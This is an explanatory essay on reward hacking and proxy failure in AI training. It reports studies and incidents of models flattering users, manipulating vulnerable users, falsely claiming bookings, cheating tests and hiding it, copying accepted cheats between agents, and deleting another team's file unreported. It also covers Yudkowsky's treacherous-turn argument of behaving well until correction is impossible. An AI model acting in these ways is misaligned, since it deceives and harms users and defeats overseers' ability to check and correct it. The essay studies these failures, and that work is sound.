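Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain why human institutions can work despite so many imperfect incentives. A complete contract would specify what each party must do and what they receive in every possible situation. Nobody can write one, because people can't foresee everything, working out the details costs too much, and a court may not be able to check whether someone kept a promise.

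Their example is a contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. Neither party means that the farmer must deliver after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or that the buyer must pay for rotten peas, but the contract doesn't state these exceptions. Law and custom supply them. Even without a clause about rotten peas, the farmer knows that sending them would be wrong and could damage the farm's reputation or perhaps lead to a lawsuit.

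The rewards that designers write for AI systems have gaps for much the same reasons, so Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield regard misspecified rewards as routine and largely unavoidable. Law and custom fill the gaps for the farmer, but nothing equivalent does so for a system that pursues only its reward. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose research on building AI that can work out such implied terms as people do.

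They wrote this in 2018. Some language models can now infer what a designer meant, as one did in the boat game described earlier, but understanding an intention doesn't guarantee acting on it. For example, the Wells Fargo employees who forged signatures presumably knew that customers hadn't asked for the accounts.

AI designers start with an advantage over employers because they choose what a system trains on, whereas employees arrive with personal goals and need pay or some other reason to cooperate. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that this advantage shrinks once training begins on a flawed reward. The system may then do things that score well but go against the designer's interests, and the designer has to anticipate them, much as an employer does with staff paid on commission.

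## Language models trained on approval, audience response and test results

Developers who train a language model face much the same problem as Wells Fargo's managers. They can't directly reward what they want, so they reward something easier to measure, usually people's ratings of answers, the response of users or audiences, or the results of automatic tests.

### Where the training score comes from

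Human ratings usually reach the language model through a reward model, as in the experiments described earlier. A common version, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each answer a score r. It predicts that a rater will prefer answer A to answer B with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

The probability is 50% if the scores are equal, 73% if A leads by 1 point, and 95% if A leads by 3 points.

The score is a proxy for what raters prefer, which is itself a proxy for the developer's goal of true, useful and safe answers. Raters often find complex answers hard to judge, so they may favour long ones that look thorough. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey, reports that models write longer answers as training goes on, padding them with repetition and formatting. Length explains much of the apparent improvement from standard training. Some developers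 use an AI judge instead of human raters, which is cheaper, but the model can then exploit the judge's blind spots.

A developer can also train a model on how real users or audiences respond to its output, such as whether they click a thumbs-up button, buy a product or share a post. These responses cost almost nothing to collect. They are a proxy for whether the output helped people, but people usually respond before they know whether it did.

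Automatic tests run a program on a list of inputs, or compare the final answer to a maths problem with the correct one. The first is a proxy for software that works on every input, and the second for sound reasoning. Flattery doesn't affect the score, but a test covers only what someone thought to include. A valid proof and a made-up argument get the same score if both end with the right answer.

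### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up button

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and the new version was far too flattering and agreeable. AI researchers call this sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

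OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, covering whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published rules, and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI says this signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The update also changed memory and added fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

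As a hypothetical example of how this can happen, suppose someone asks for an opinion on a bad business plan. An honest answer scores 8 on the primary signal and 5 with users, and a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If user feedback has 10% of the weight, the honest answer scores higher overall, 7.7 to 6.3. If it has 50%, the flattering answer scores higher, 7.5 to 6.5. With these same ratings, the flattering answer comes out ahead whenever user feedback has more than a third of the weight.

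Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests of maths, coding and conversation generally looked good. A small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy. The company released the update despite the testers' impressions, and later said that this "was the wrong call".

The user trial could hardly have caught the problem, because it measured thumbs-up clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage. A model trained to be better at winning approval will do better in a trial that measures approval. The expert testers' impressions were more informative because OpenAI had not trained the model to please them.

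OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. On Sunday it changed the model's standing instructions, which reduced much of the harm, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day. It promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to let bad behaviour block a release even when the model's test results were good. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account that the company published first, blamed the problem on too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

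ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. The full release multiplied the harm, but users in the small trial had already had the same model. OpenAI had made the model worse before then by making a bad change to the proxy it rewarded, and the model would probably have been just as sycophantic with a thousand users.

Growth in personal conversations may also have contributed. OpenAI said that people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more than they had a year before. A thumbs-up is a reasonable guide to whether a spreadsheet formula worked but a poor guide to whether someone should leave their husband, so it would have become a worse proxy as more conversations became personal. This explanation is plausible, but OpenAI gave no figures that could confirm it.

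### Harm aimed at a few users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, published five months before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what training on thumbs-up clicks could do. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that had already had safety training. In each round, the model talked to users simulated by another language model, which gave its replies a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. Training then made the replies that got a thumbs-up more likely.

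They tried four kinds of conversation:

- Users in a therapy chat wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and gave good ratings to a chatbot that supported them. The chatbot learned to encourage them.
- Users asked the chatbot to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed and they couldn't see the error. The chatbot learned to say that it had made the booking, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea.
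- Users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. They gave better ratings later if they tried it and enjoyed it, so the chatbot learned to leave out the risks.
- Users asked about politics, and the chatbot learned to agree strongly with whatever they believed, however extreme.

The harmful replies appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. This shows that optimising further for the same proxy can do more harm. It doesn't show that the proxy ever helped, because the original model already behaved well in nearly all of these conversations and the simulated users rewarded it for behaving badly.

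In a more realistic version of the therapy chat, most users rewarded good advice and a minority rewarded encouragement to do harm. Even when that minority was just 2% of users, the model learned to encourage them to do harm while giving everyone else suitable advice. Their background information implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model still learned to identify them when the researchers removed those hints but left other differences between the groups.

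Targeting like this is hard to notice. If 2% of users are susceptible, someone who read 100 random conversations would see only two with a susceptible user on average, and would have a 13% chance of seeing none. Yet 2% of ChatGPT's users in April 2025 would have been 10 million people. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity didn't reveal the problem either, because the model trained with 2% susceptible users scored no differently from the original.

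Paid raters are harder to exploit in this way because the model usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. A user who has described a lonely week and a drinking problem has given the model much more information to exploit.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. They mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, but this didn't help much in the therapy chats, even when the examples made up three-quarters of the data. The added examples did improve the model's scores on safety tests, which could have given a developer false confidence. For the second remedy, they used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying about successful bookings and learned to talk users out of booking instead.

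The same harmful behaviour emerged in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, so it was not limited to one small model. The researchers also tested whether rewarding the chatbot for feedback over as many as ten turns would lead to more manipulation. Training became unstable, and they saw no significant increase in harm compared with using one or two turns. They expect better training methods to change this, but the experiment provides no evidence for that expectation.

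The study's main weakness is that it involved no real users. The researchers point to a separate study by Wen and colleagues (2024), in which models trained on human ratings became better at convincing people that wrong answers were right. That makes the general mechanism more credible, but it is still unknown how many real users would reward a chatbot for encouraging them to take drugs.

There is also some evidence that greater capability makes sycophancy worse. Wang and colleagues describe a test of twelve leading models in which the larger ones were more sycophantic, apparently because they were better at working out what the user believed. But models also differ in their training, so size may not be the cause.

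### Simulated customers, voters and readers

A company that writes advertisements may care more about whether they sell than whether readers approve of them. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what happens to honesty when developers train models to win over an audience. (Moloch is a god who demands sacrifices, and some writers on AI use the name for competition that makes everyone give up something they value.)

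El and Zou trained two open models, Qwen and Llama, each with about 8 billion parameters, to write sales pitches for Amazon products, campaign statements for candidates and social media posts about news stories. GPT-4o-mini simulated an audience of 20 people with different life stories, who each read two versions of every message and chose one. Training made the models more likely to write the kind of message that most of the audience preferred. In a second method, called text feedback, the models also learned to predict what the audience thought of each version. GPT-4o then checked the messages for false or misleading claims against the original product descriptions, biographies and articles.

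According to the paper's summary, a 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, a 4.9% gain in votes with 22.3% more disinformation, and a 7.5% increase in engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. The sales figure means that the audience chose the trained model's pitch over the untrained model's 56.3% of the time, not that it sold 6.3% more. The increases in deception are relative to low starting rates. The pairs of figures for sales and votes combine results from different training runs. The table gives matching results for text feedback.

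| Task | Model | Audience chose trained model | Misleading before training | Misleading after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Misleading messages became more common in five of the six cases, although the models were instructed to stay truthful. Qwen's social media posts changed the most. In one example, an article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, and the trained model's post said 80. Llama's social media posts contained less disinformation, even though they won over more of the audience.

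El and Zou also tested Llama's sales pitches on real people, who chose the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%. This is good evidence that training a model on simulated customers can make it more persuasive to real ones. But deception can't explain much of the gain, and looks more like a by-product of training. Only 2.6% of the trained model's pitches were misleading, so even if all of them had won instead of half, they would have added just 1.3 percentage points. Most of the improvement must have come from something else, such as livelier writing or exaggeration too vague for GPT-4o to flag.

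The results also depend on how researchers describe the simulated people. When El and Zou described them by age, sex, education and income instead of life stories, misleading sales pitches and populist campaign statements still became more common. But disinformation in campaign statements didn't change on average, and disinformation on social media fell in three of four training runs.

Unlike these simulated audiences, real people may know that a claim is false, return a disappointing product or warn other buyers in a review. El and Zou acknowledge that training on real people's responses might therefore produce less misinformation. It could also produce more, if real readers spend less time on each post than GPT-4o-mini does.

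The study compared models before and after a single pass through the training data. It used two models of about the same size and the same number of simulated people throughout, so it doesn't show how deception changes with stronger optimisation, greater capability or a larger audience. Popularity was mostly a poor proxy for honesty from the start, though it suited a seller or candidate who only wanted to win. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's own service, the service rejected the election task, but they found no comparable restriction on training for sales or social media.

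### Passing tests without doing the task

Automatic tests avoid some of these problems, but a model can still pass one without solving the task. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks that required finding a hidden string called a flag. The models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. They got the other flags by, for example, searching the web for published solutions or reading the testing software's files.

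Kouremetis then told the models not to cheat. The strictest instructions listed forbidden actions and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Under these instructions, the overall cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four of the models cheated more.

Asking a model afterwards whether it cheated isn't a reliable check. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that models in its cybersecurity tests didn't consistently acknowledge their attempts to cheat, and described these attempts as wrong less than half the time. The models often said their actions were allowed, and some may have misunderstood the rules.

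Training on tests like these rewards any method that passes. A model that finds the published solution scores the same as one that breaks into the simulated system, and usually does much less work.

### Cheating that spreads to other tasks

A developer might tolerate some cheating on coding exercises if it stayed there. But in 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that it can spread into wider misbehaviour, in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, by MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues. ("Production RL" is the reinforcement learning that a company uses to train its actual products.)

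Other researchers have found similar effects. Wang and colleagues conclude from this work that apparently harmless shortcuts can develop into deception and attempts to get around oversight. They suggest that the model learns to treat satisfying the checker as separate from doing the task, and can then apply that lesson elsewhere. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) mentions an August 2026 Anthropic study in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously. Williams and colleagues found that harmful habits from one kind of conversation often appeared in other kinds.

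A coding test that accepts cheating is a bad proxy from the start, unlike one that works at first and later fails. The damage grows because the model applies what it learned from that test to other tasks, including ones with good tests. A flawed test can therefore matter even when the exercise it marks is unimportant.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Models can also learn to cheat from one another without further training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents, which are models that use tools and carry out tasks on their own. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. Each agent had instructions not to get around the tests and to report an impossible task. An agent cheated if it wrote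 code to pass the faulty test anyway, for instance by returning the wrong answer for that one input.

Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model. When it worked alone, it cheated 7% of the time. In teams that could see a record of earlier work, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, even though the record was still empty. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions, which said that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. When agents working alone read that sentence, 30 of 68 (44%) cheated, so telling agents what the proxy was made them more likely to exploit it.

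After seeing a cheat in the record that the system had accepted, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The next table comes from another experiment, in which Vaid varied the number of accepted cheats in the record.

| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

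Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model in the experiments, never cheated. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen a cheat accepted.

Vaid suggests that agents may copy an accepted cheat because it looks like permission or because it shows them a method that works. Permission seems to matter, because agents copied a cheat much more often when the record described it as accepted than when it described the same cheat as rejected. But most agents copied it even when the record said it was rejected, so the method probably matters too. A cheat can still spread after it is caught if other agents can read it. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated anyway.

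Honest agents could limit the spread by posting a warning in the team's chat. After the warning, 20% of agents still cheated if the system had not yet labelled the cheat, compared with 82% if it had already accepted it.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the work of six neighbours, and one planted agent always cheated. When the honest agents stayed silent, the share that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three more rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

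Team size alone didn't cause cheating. When the record was empty, none of the 155 agents sampled from teams of 7 cheated, and only 2 of the 159 sampled from teams of 256 did. But size could still matter indirectly. Suppose each agent has a 1% chance of cheating without an example to follow. The chance that at least one agent cheats is then about 7% in a team of 7 and 92% in a team of 256. If all the agents can read each other's work, one cheat may be enough to spread the method. The larger team is therefore much more likely to discover how to exploit the same faulty test and pass the method on.

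The habit of breaking rules didn't always last. Agents that had already seen a cheat accepted broke the rules on the next problem 70% of the time if they stayed in the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents that had started with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents that worked on a second problem followed the rules. Because the models' parameters stayed fixed, these experiments can't show whether training on the accepted work would make the habit permanent.

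Vaid's experiments are strong evidence that cheating can spread between agents. They don't measure how often it starts in ordinary use, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test.

### Whether stronger models cheat more

The largest recent comparison, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, does not support the idea that the strongest models cheat most because they are better at exploiting tests. The tracker, which the security company launched in December 2026, measures how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks and averages the results over 25 scenarios. The table shows some of these results, including figures that InternetUA reports.

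| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives an example of cheating. An agent asked to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it. This freed up space, but the person who asked for it presumably didn't want a colleague's work deleted.

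GPT-6.2 Astra is one of the strongest models available and had the lowest cheating rate, so the tracker does not show that stronger models cheat more. It also doesn't show that capability prevents cheating, because the developers also train their models differently. Google released Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen within a week of each other, and one cheated more than twice as often as the other.

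AISI's tests support the same conclusion. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of 475 runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%. The rate does not rise steadily from one version to the next, and the differences are small enough to be due to chance. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese account of the tests, reports that AISI thinks cheating depends largely on how developers train a model, not only on its capability.

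Other tests have found newer models cheating more. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes an experiment by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's models had to beat a chess program that was too strong for them. The older o1-preview tried to hack the game in 36% of its runs, while the later o3 did so in 88% and never won a game fairly. Forkast reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested before.

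These results could have occurred because the models were better at finding exploits, or because their training rewarded wins and passes more strongly. To separate these explanations, a developer would need to train models of several sizes in the same way and give them the same chances to cheat.

A model's rank also depends on the test. The two Anthropic models cheated less than the three OpenAI models in AISI's tests, but OpenAI's newest models did better than Anthropic's in Gray Swan's tests. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's experiments but cheated in 4.1% of Gray Swan's runs. GPT-5.6 Luna rarely cheated when working alone but nearly always did after seeing a cheat that had been accepted, so a model's cheating rate when working alone may be a poor predictor of how it will behave in a team.

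The tracker may also become a proxy that developers pursue, since a low cheating rate is good for business. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, which should prevent models from memorising them during training. But a developer could train a model on similar scenarios until its score improves. The customer benefits if this teaches the model to respect other people's files. If the model only learns to recognise the kind of situation that Gray Swan tests, the customer may still lose a 9,100-megabyte file.

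## The argument from these cases to the goals AI systems learn

An AI agent that deletes a colleague's file does limited damage, and somebody will probably notice. Some AI researchers expect failures of this kind to become much worse once AI systems run large parts of the economy or can outwit the people who check them. Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote the two main statements of this worry.

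### Getting what you measure

In the 2019 essay *What failure looks like*, Christiano imagines trying to influence a voter called Bob. It is easy to measure whether Bob votes for Alice, so someone who wants to persuade him can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Trial and error isn't enough to help Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, because we need to understand why our help would lead to good results.

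Christiano distinguishes reducing reported crime from preventing crime, and raising people's reported satisfaction from helping them live well. Goals we can measure are already easier to pursue than goals we can't, and he expects machine learning to widen this gap because it can search through an enormous number of strategies.

A police force might use complaints and people's reported sense of security as proxies for safety. It can improve both at first by preventing crime, but Christiano fears it will eventually improve them by hiding its failures and suppressing complaints.

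For a while, people notice such problems and improve the proxies. But as the systems become more complex, people can no longer work out repairs by reasoning alone. They have to find those by trial and error too, and they judge them by something easy to measure. Everyone may never agree at one time that things have gone wrong, because people will in fact be getting richer for a while. A country that slows down will fall behind its rivals.

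Christiano thinks people will most likely avoid catastrophe. In this story, they mainly lose influence over the future. People who want humanity to choose its own direction would not be content in such a world, though those who only want a comfortable life might be.

The second half of the essay is about AI systems that seek influence. Such a system would score well in training, because a good score would help it gain influence. Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce one. Many different goals could lead a system to seek influence, which makes the problem more likely. But developers improve models gradually, so a model might learn to do roughly the right thing before it is sophisticated enough to gain anything by scheming.

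### Good behaviour that doesn't carry over

Yudkowsky's argument in Arbital's *Context disaster* is about a single AI system that becomes more capable. A context disaster occurs when the system does good while it is weak but causes harm once it is stronger.

Suppose programmers build an AI to make people smile, an example Yudkowsky admits is far too simple. While the AI is weak, it can only make people smile by doing its job well, so smiles are a valid proxy for happiness at that stage. A stronger AI could instead get smiles by giving people heroin or filling the galaxy with tiny models of smiling faces.

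Let V be the value of the outcome to people, with 0 for never running the AI at all. Let U be what the AI maximises, such as smiles. From the policies it can work out and carry out, the AI picks the one with the highest expected U. Write π₁ for its choice when it has few options and π₂ for its choice when it has many. The simplest kind of context disaster occurs if

E[V | π₁] > 0 but E[V | π₂] < 0.

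The AI's objective, U, is the same in both cases. Programmers can forbid the bad options they see during development, but a more capable AI may find a similar option that they didn't think of.

A context disaster can also come from deception, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a treacherous turn. Suppose the AI gets 10 smiles a day by working well and could get 1,000 a day by handing out heroin. If it hands out heroin today, the programmers correct it tomorrow, and it gets 10,990 smiles over 1,000 days. If it works well for 100 days, until nobody can correct it, and then hands out heroin, it gets 901,000, so an AI that understands this will behave perfectly for the first 100 days.

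Yudkowsky's third category covers systems that start to behave strangely when they use more computation. For instance, a more intelligent AI might consider more far-fetched possibilities, until tiny chances of enormous effects dominate its decisions.

The philosopher John Danaher objected that developers could test an AI in a closed environment before releasing it. Yudkowsky replies with the example of a stranger who promises you a billion dollars on Wednesday, in a deal that would let a con man steal ten billion from you. On Tuesday you test the stranger by asking for five-dollar bills. Both an altruist and a con man would hand them over, so you learn almost nothing from the test. Better evidence would have to come from another source, such as a record of the AI's reasoning that begins before the AI first thought of hiding it.

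This reply applies only to a system that can plan ahead and already has a goal to protect. For any other system, good behaviour in tests is ordinary evidence, though it may not cover situations the tests left out.

The argument is still in dispute. The essay *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* restates it as roughly the claim that developers will train AI on tasks that are easy to grade, in situations where it can't cause a disaster, and that the AI will then become far more intelligent and have far more opportunities. The essay argues that this case for alarm is much weaker than its supporters claim.

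### The argument as five premises

To get from search engines, feeds and banks to the goals of future AI systems, we need something like these premises:

1. Known proxies helped at first and did harm because the systems that used them grew.
2. The causes are general enough to apply to future AI.
3. The scores that developers use to train AI are proxies for what they want.
4. Trained models come to pursue the score, or something near it.
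5. More capable models will exploit the gap between the proxy and the goal faster than people can repair it.

Christiano and Yudkowsky rely on different parts of this argument. Christiano's first story could come true even if no model pursues its training score, because companies could keep using whichever models raise profits, whatever those models are disposed to do. Yudkowsky doesn't need any historical cases, because the point about wider options is a matter of logic. But he does need models to pursue something consistently enough to count as maximising it.

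### Whether growth caused the failures

The evidence so far supports the first premise in some cases. Optimizing harder against the same reward model eventually made answers worse, as scored by the gold model, and higher sales targets at Wells Fargo coincided with more empty accounts. But GPT-4o's sycophancy came mostly from a bad change to the training signals.

Another difficulty is that social media may offer little evidence about whether an AI will end up working against its own developer. A platform earns money when people stay and click, so an algorithm that ranks by engagement may do just what its developer wants. If so, the proxy hasn't failed by the developer's standard, and users lose out because their interests conflict with the developer's.

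Conflict of interest explains only part of what happened, though. Facebook's extra points for angry reactions apparently gained the company nothing, and the sales targets at Wells Fargo eventually cost the bank's owners billions of dollars.

Still, the objection makes social media feeds a weaker precedent for AI than Russell's argument suggests. The reward-model experiments are better evidence, because the same researchers chose the proxy and defined the goal, and they had no reason to prefer a bad result.

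The distinction also affects the remedy, because a company that has mismeasured its own goal has every reason to find a better measure, while one that profits from the harm may have to be forced to change. *Clarifying “What failure looks like”* (Clarke, 2020) gives Facebook as an example. The company knew about problems with misinformation and data protection around the 2016 US election, but it spent $17 million on lobbying in 2019, when regulators were trying to introduce new rules. Conflicts of interest therefore weaken the first premise, but they also support the fifth, because they give us a reason to expect slow repairs.

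### How general the causes are

Noise, omitted features and people who adapt to a score can affect almost any proxy. Whether they do harm depends on the details.

Neth gives a mathematical example in which pursuing an incomplete proxy causes no harm. A charity has $5 million to divide between two programmes, x and y. A million dollars spent on y does twice as much good as a million spent on x, so the total good is x + 2y. The charity can measure only its spending on y, so it keeps moving money there until x gets nothing. If it began with $3 million on x and $2 million on y, the total good rises from 7 to 10. This is the best possible result, even though spending on x, the omitted feature, has fallen to its minimum, as the theorem about omitted features predicts.

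Profit can also become a better guide to value as a market gains buyers and sellers. It is therefore believable that the second premise can hold for AI, but we would need evidence about the particular proxy to claim that it will.

The type of growth also matters. BuzzFeed and the Polish parties changed what they wrote because Facebook's ranking reached nearly everyone. When a laboratory trains a model in private, no publishers are responding to it, so Facebook's case is weak evidence about that stage. It is more relevant to what happens after release, when website owners and advertisers start trying to influence a popular model's answers.

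### Scores as proxies

The third premise is the least controversial, but some scores are much closer to the goal than others. If a mathematician wants a proof of a particular theorem and a program checks every step, a high score and success are nearly the same thing. A thumbs-up is a much less reliable measure of whether personal advice was good.

The argument is therefore strongest for tasks whose results take a long time to appear or are hard to judge. Christiano's examples are of this type. By contrast, an AI that writes verified proofs could become far more capable while its score still reflected what mathematicians want, at least as long as they have stated the right theorem.

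### Whether models pursue their reward

Yudkowsky and others have often described a trained AI as if it wanted a high score. The AI researcher Alex Turner objected to this in 2022, in *Reward is not the optimization target*. Turner's argument concerns policy-gradient methods, which developers commonly use to train language models. The model tries an action a in a situation s and receives a reward R. The algorithm then changes the model's parameters θ by roughly

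Δθ = ε × R × ∇log π(a | s).

The last factor is the direction of change that makes the action more likely, and ε sets the size of the step. A high reward therefore strengthens whatever led the model to act as it did. The formula does not require the model to represent the reward, let alone want it.

Suppose a model gets a reward of 1 for writing a working program. It might have written the program because it was trying to help the user, trying to pass the tests, or imitating good programmers. The update strengthens whichever of these led it to write the program. Turner concludes that we can't infer a model's goal from its reward alone.

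Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer only if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. An agent rewarded for eating pizza, for example, would have to prefer the reward without the pizza to the pizza without the reward. By this definition, a coding model that passes a test by writing the expected answers into its code isn't necessarily a reward optimizer, because it might not try to change the reward number that the training program records.

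Some evidence supports Turner's view. Researchers at Anthropic tried to lead a model step by step towards editing its own reward function, and the model edited it in far fewer than 1% of about 33,000 trials. But the experiment doesn't rule out subtler ways of seeking reward. A model whose goal is reward and one whose goal is to pass tests would behave the same way most of the time.

The objection also has limits. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern argued to Turner that a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms do target reward. An obvious case is a system that predicts the reward from each possible plan and chooses the plan with the highest prediction. Best-of-n sampling is another, because the selection program picks the highest-scoring answer whatever the language model is disposed to do.

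Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than in 2022, partly because language models are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins. If a model's reasoning already includes the idea of getting a high reward, training can strengthen that idea. Turner still doesn't expect ordinary training to produce a full reward optimizer.

Even if Turner is right, models could come to pursue something closely related to the score, such as passing the visible tests or pleasing the user. That would be enough to make the fourth premise true.

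### A coin at the end of the level

A model can also learn the wrong objective when its reward is exactly what the designers want. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco and colleagues showed this with CoinRun, a game in which the player runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. They rewarded agents only for getting the coin, which was at the far right end of every training level.

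When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agents still avoided the obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end of the level. They had apparently learned to go right rather than to get the coin. During training, going right had always led to the coin, so both goals earned the same reward.

Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for the wrong goal. It differs from reward hacking, which increases an agent's reward, because the agents that ran past the coin got less.

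In another of their games, agents earned a reward for opening chests, and each chest required a key. There were many chests and few keys during training, so collecting every key was a good proxy for opening chests. The proxy failed when the researchers supplied many keys and few chests, because the agents kept collecting keys they couldn't use.

These results require a change to the fourth premise. A trained model may pursue anything that correlated with a high score during training, whether or not it resembles the score. Even a score that perfectly measured what the designers wanted wouldn't be enough to prevent this, because the model could still learn to pursue a proxy for that score.

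When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in as few as 2% of the training levels, the agents missed it much less often. Designers who anticipate the difference can therefore teach it through more varied training. This is harder when the important differences appear only after a system has become more capable, as in Yudkowsky's example.

It is unclear how much we can learn about language models from these agents. They had learned everything from one game, and "go right" may have been more of a reflex than a goal. A language model is trained on many descriptions of what people want from coins, keys and software, so it has a better chance of inferring what its designers intended.

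### Knowing what people want and doing it

A model that understands people's wishes may still not act on them. In Yudkowsky's story, the AI knows that its programmers don't want it to give anyone heroin, and it uses this knowledge to avoid alarming them.

Better understanding solves some problems, as in the boat game described earlier. If a model cheats only because it misreads an ambiguous instruction, a model that reads instructions better will cheat less. But better understanding can also help a model deceive people, since it has to know what a person expects to see in order to fake it.

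Training determines whether a model uses its understanding to do what the user wants or to pass the tests. If five of 100 training tasks have faulty tests that can be passed only by cheating, a model that always does what the user wants passes 95, while one that does whatever the tests reward passes all 100. The difference is small, but every round of training pushes the model toward doing whatever the tests reward.

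If the developer repairs the five faulty tests, both models score 100. Training then favours neither the model that games the tests nor the helpful one. Which disposition the model ends up with depends on how it started and on which is easier to learn. A language model that already tends to be helpful may therefore stay helpful, which is probably the best reason to doubt the fourth premise.

To find out, researchers would need cases where serving the user and scoring well require different actions. The cheating tests described earlier are such cases, and in them some models pursue a high score even when doing so fails the user, while others rarely do. A low rate of cheating is reassuring if the model isn't capable of strategic deception. If it is capable, Yudkowsky would reply that we should expect it to behave well in a test whether or not it aims to serve the user.

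### Exploitation against repair

People have long repaired bad proxies. In the 1940s, the mathematician George Dantzig invented an efficient way to solve large optimisation problems, and he later used it to plan his own diet. The computer's first answer included 500 gallons of vinegar. Dantzig took vinegar off the list of foods, and the next answer included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more attempts, he gave up and ate a common-sense diet.

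Some critics of Christiano think this is what usually happens with a new tool. People try it on everything, notice where it gives silly answers and stop using it there. Computers became extremely good at arithmetic, but people kept caring about love and justice even though those were hard to calculate.

But Dantzig's patches never produced a good diet. Each one removed a bad answer and exposed another, much as Yudkowsky would predict. This did no harm because anyone could see the diet was absurd, and Dantzig didn't have to follow it. An AI that buys the food itself, or makes mistakes that look sensible, would be harder to stop in time.

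Critics also argue that if the world is going to drift slowly out of control, there should be early signs, and they saw few by the end of the 2010s, although machine learning was already in wide use. One reply is that Christiano's story applies only once AI is responsible for most of the economy. Another is that biased algorithms and engagement-ranked feeds were early signs. The feed experiments only partly support the second reply, since they found few large effects on users' politics.

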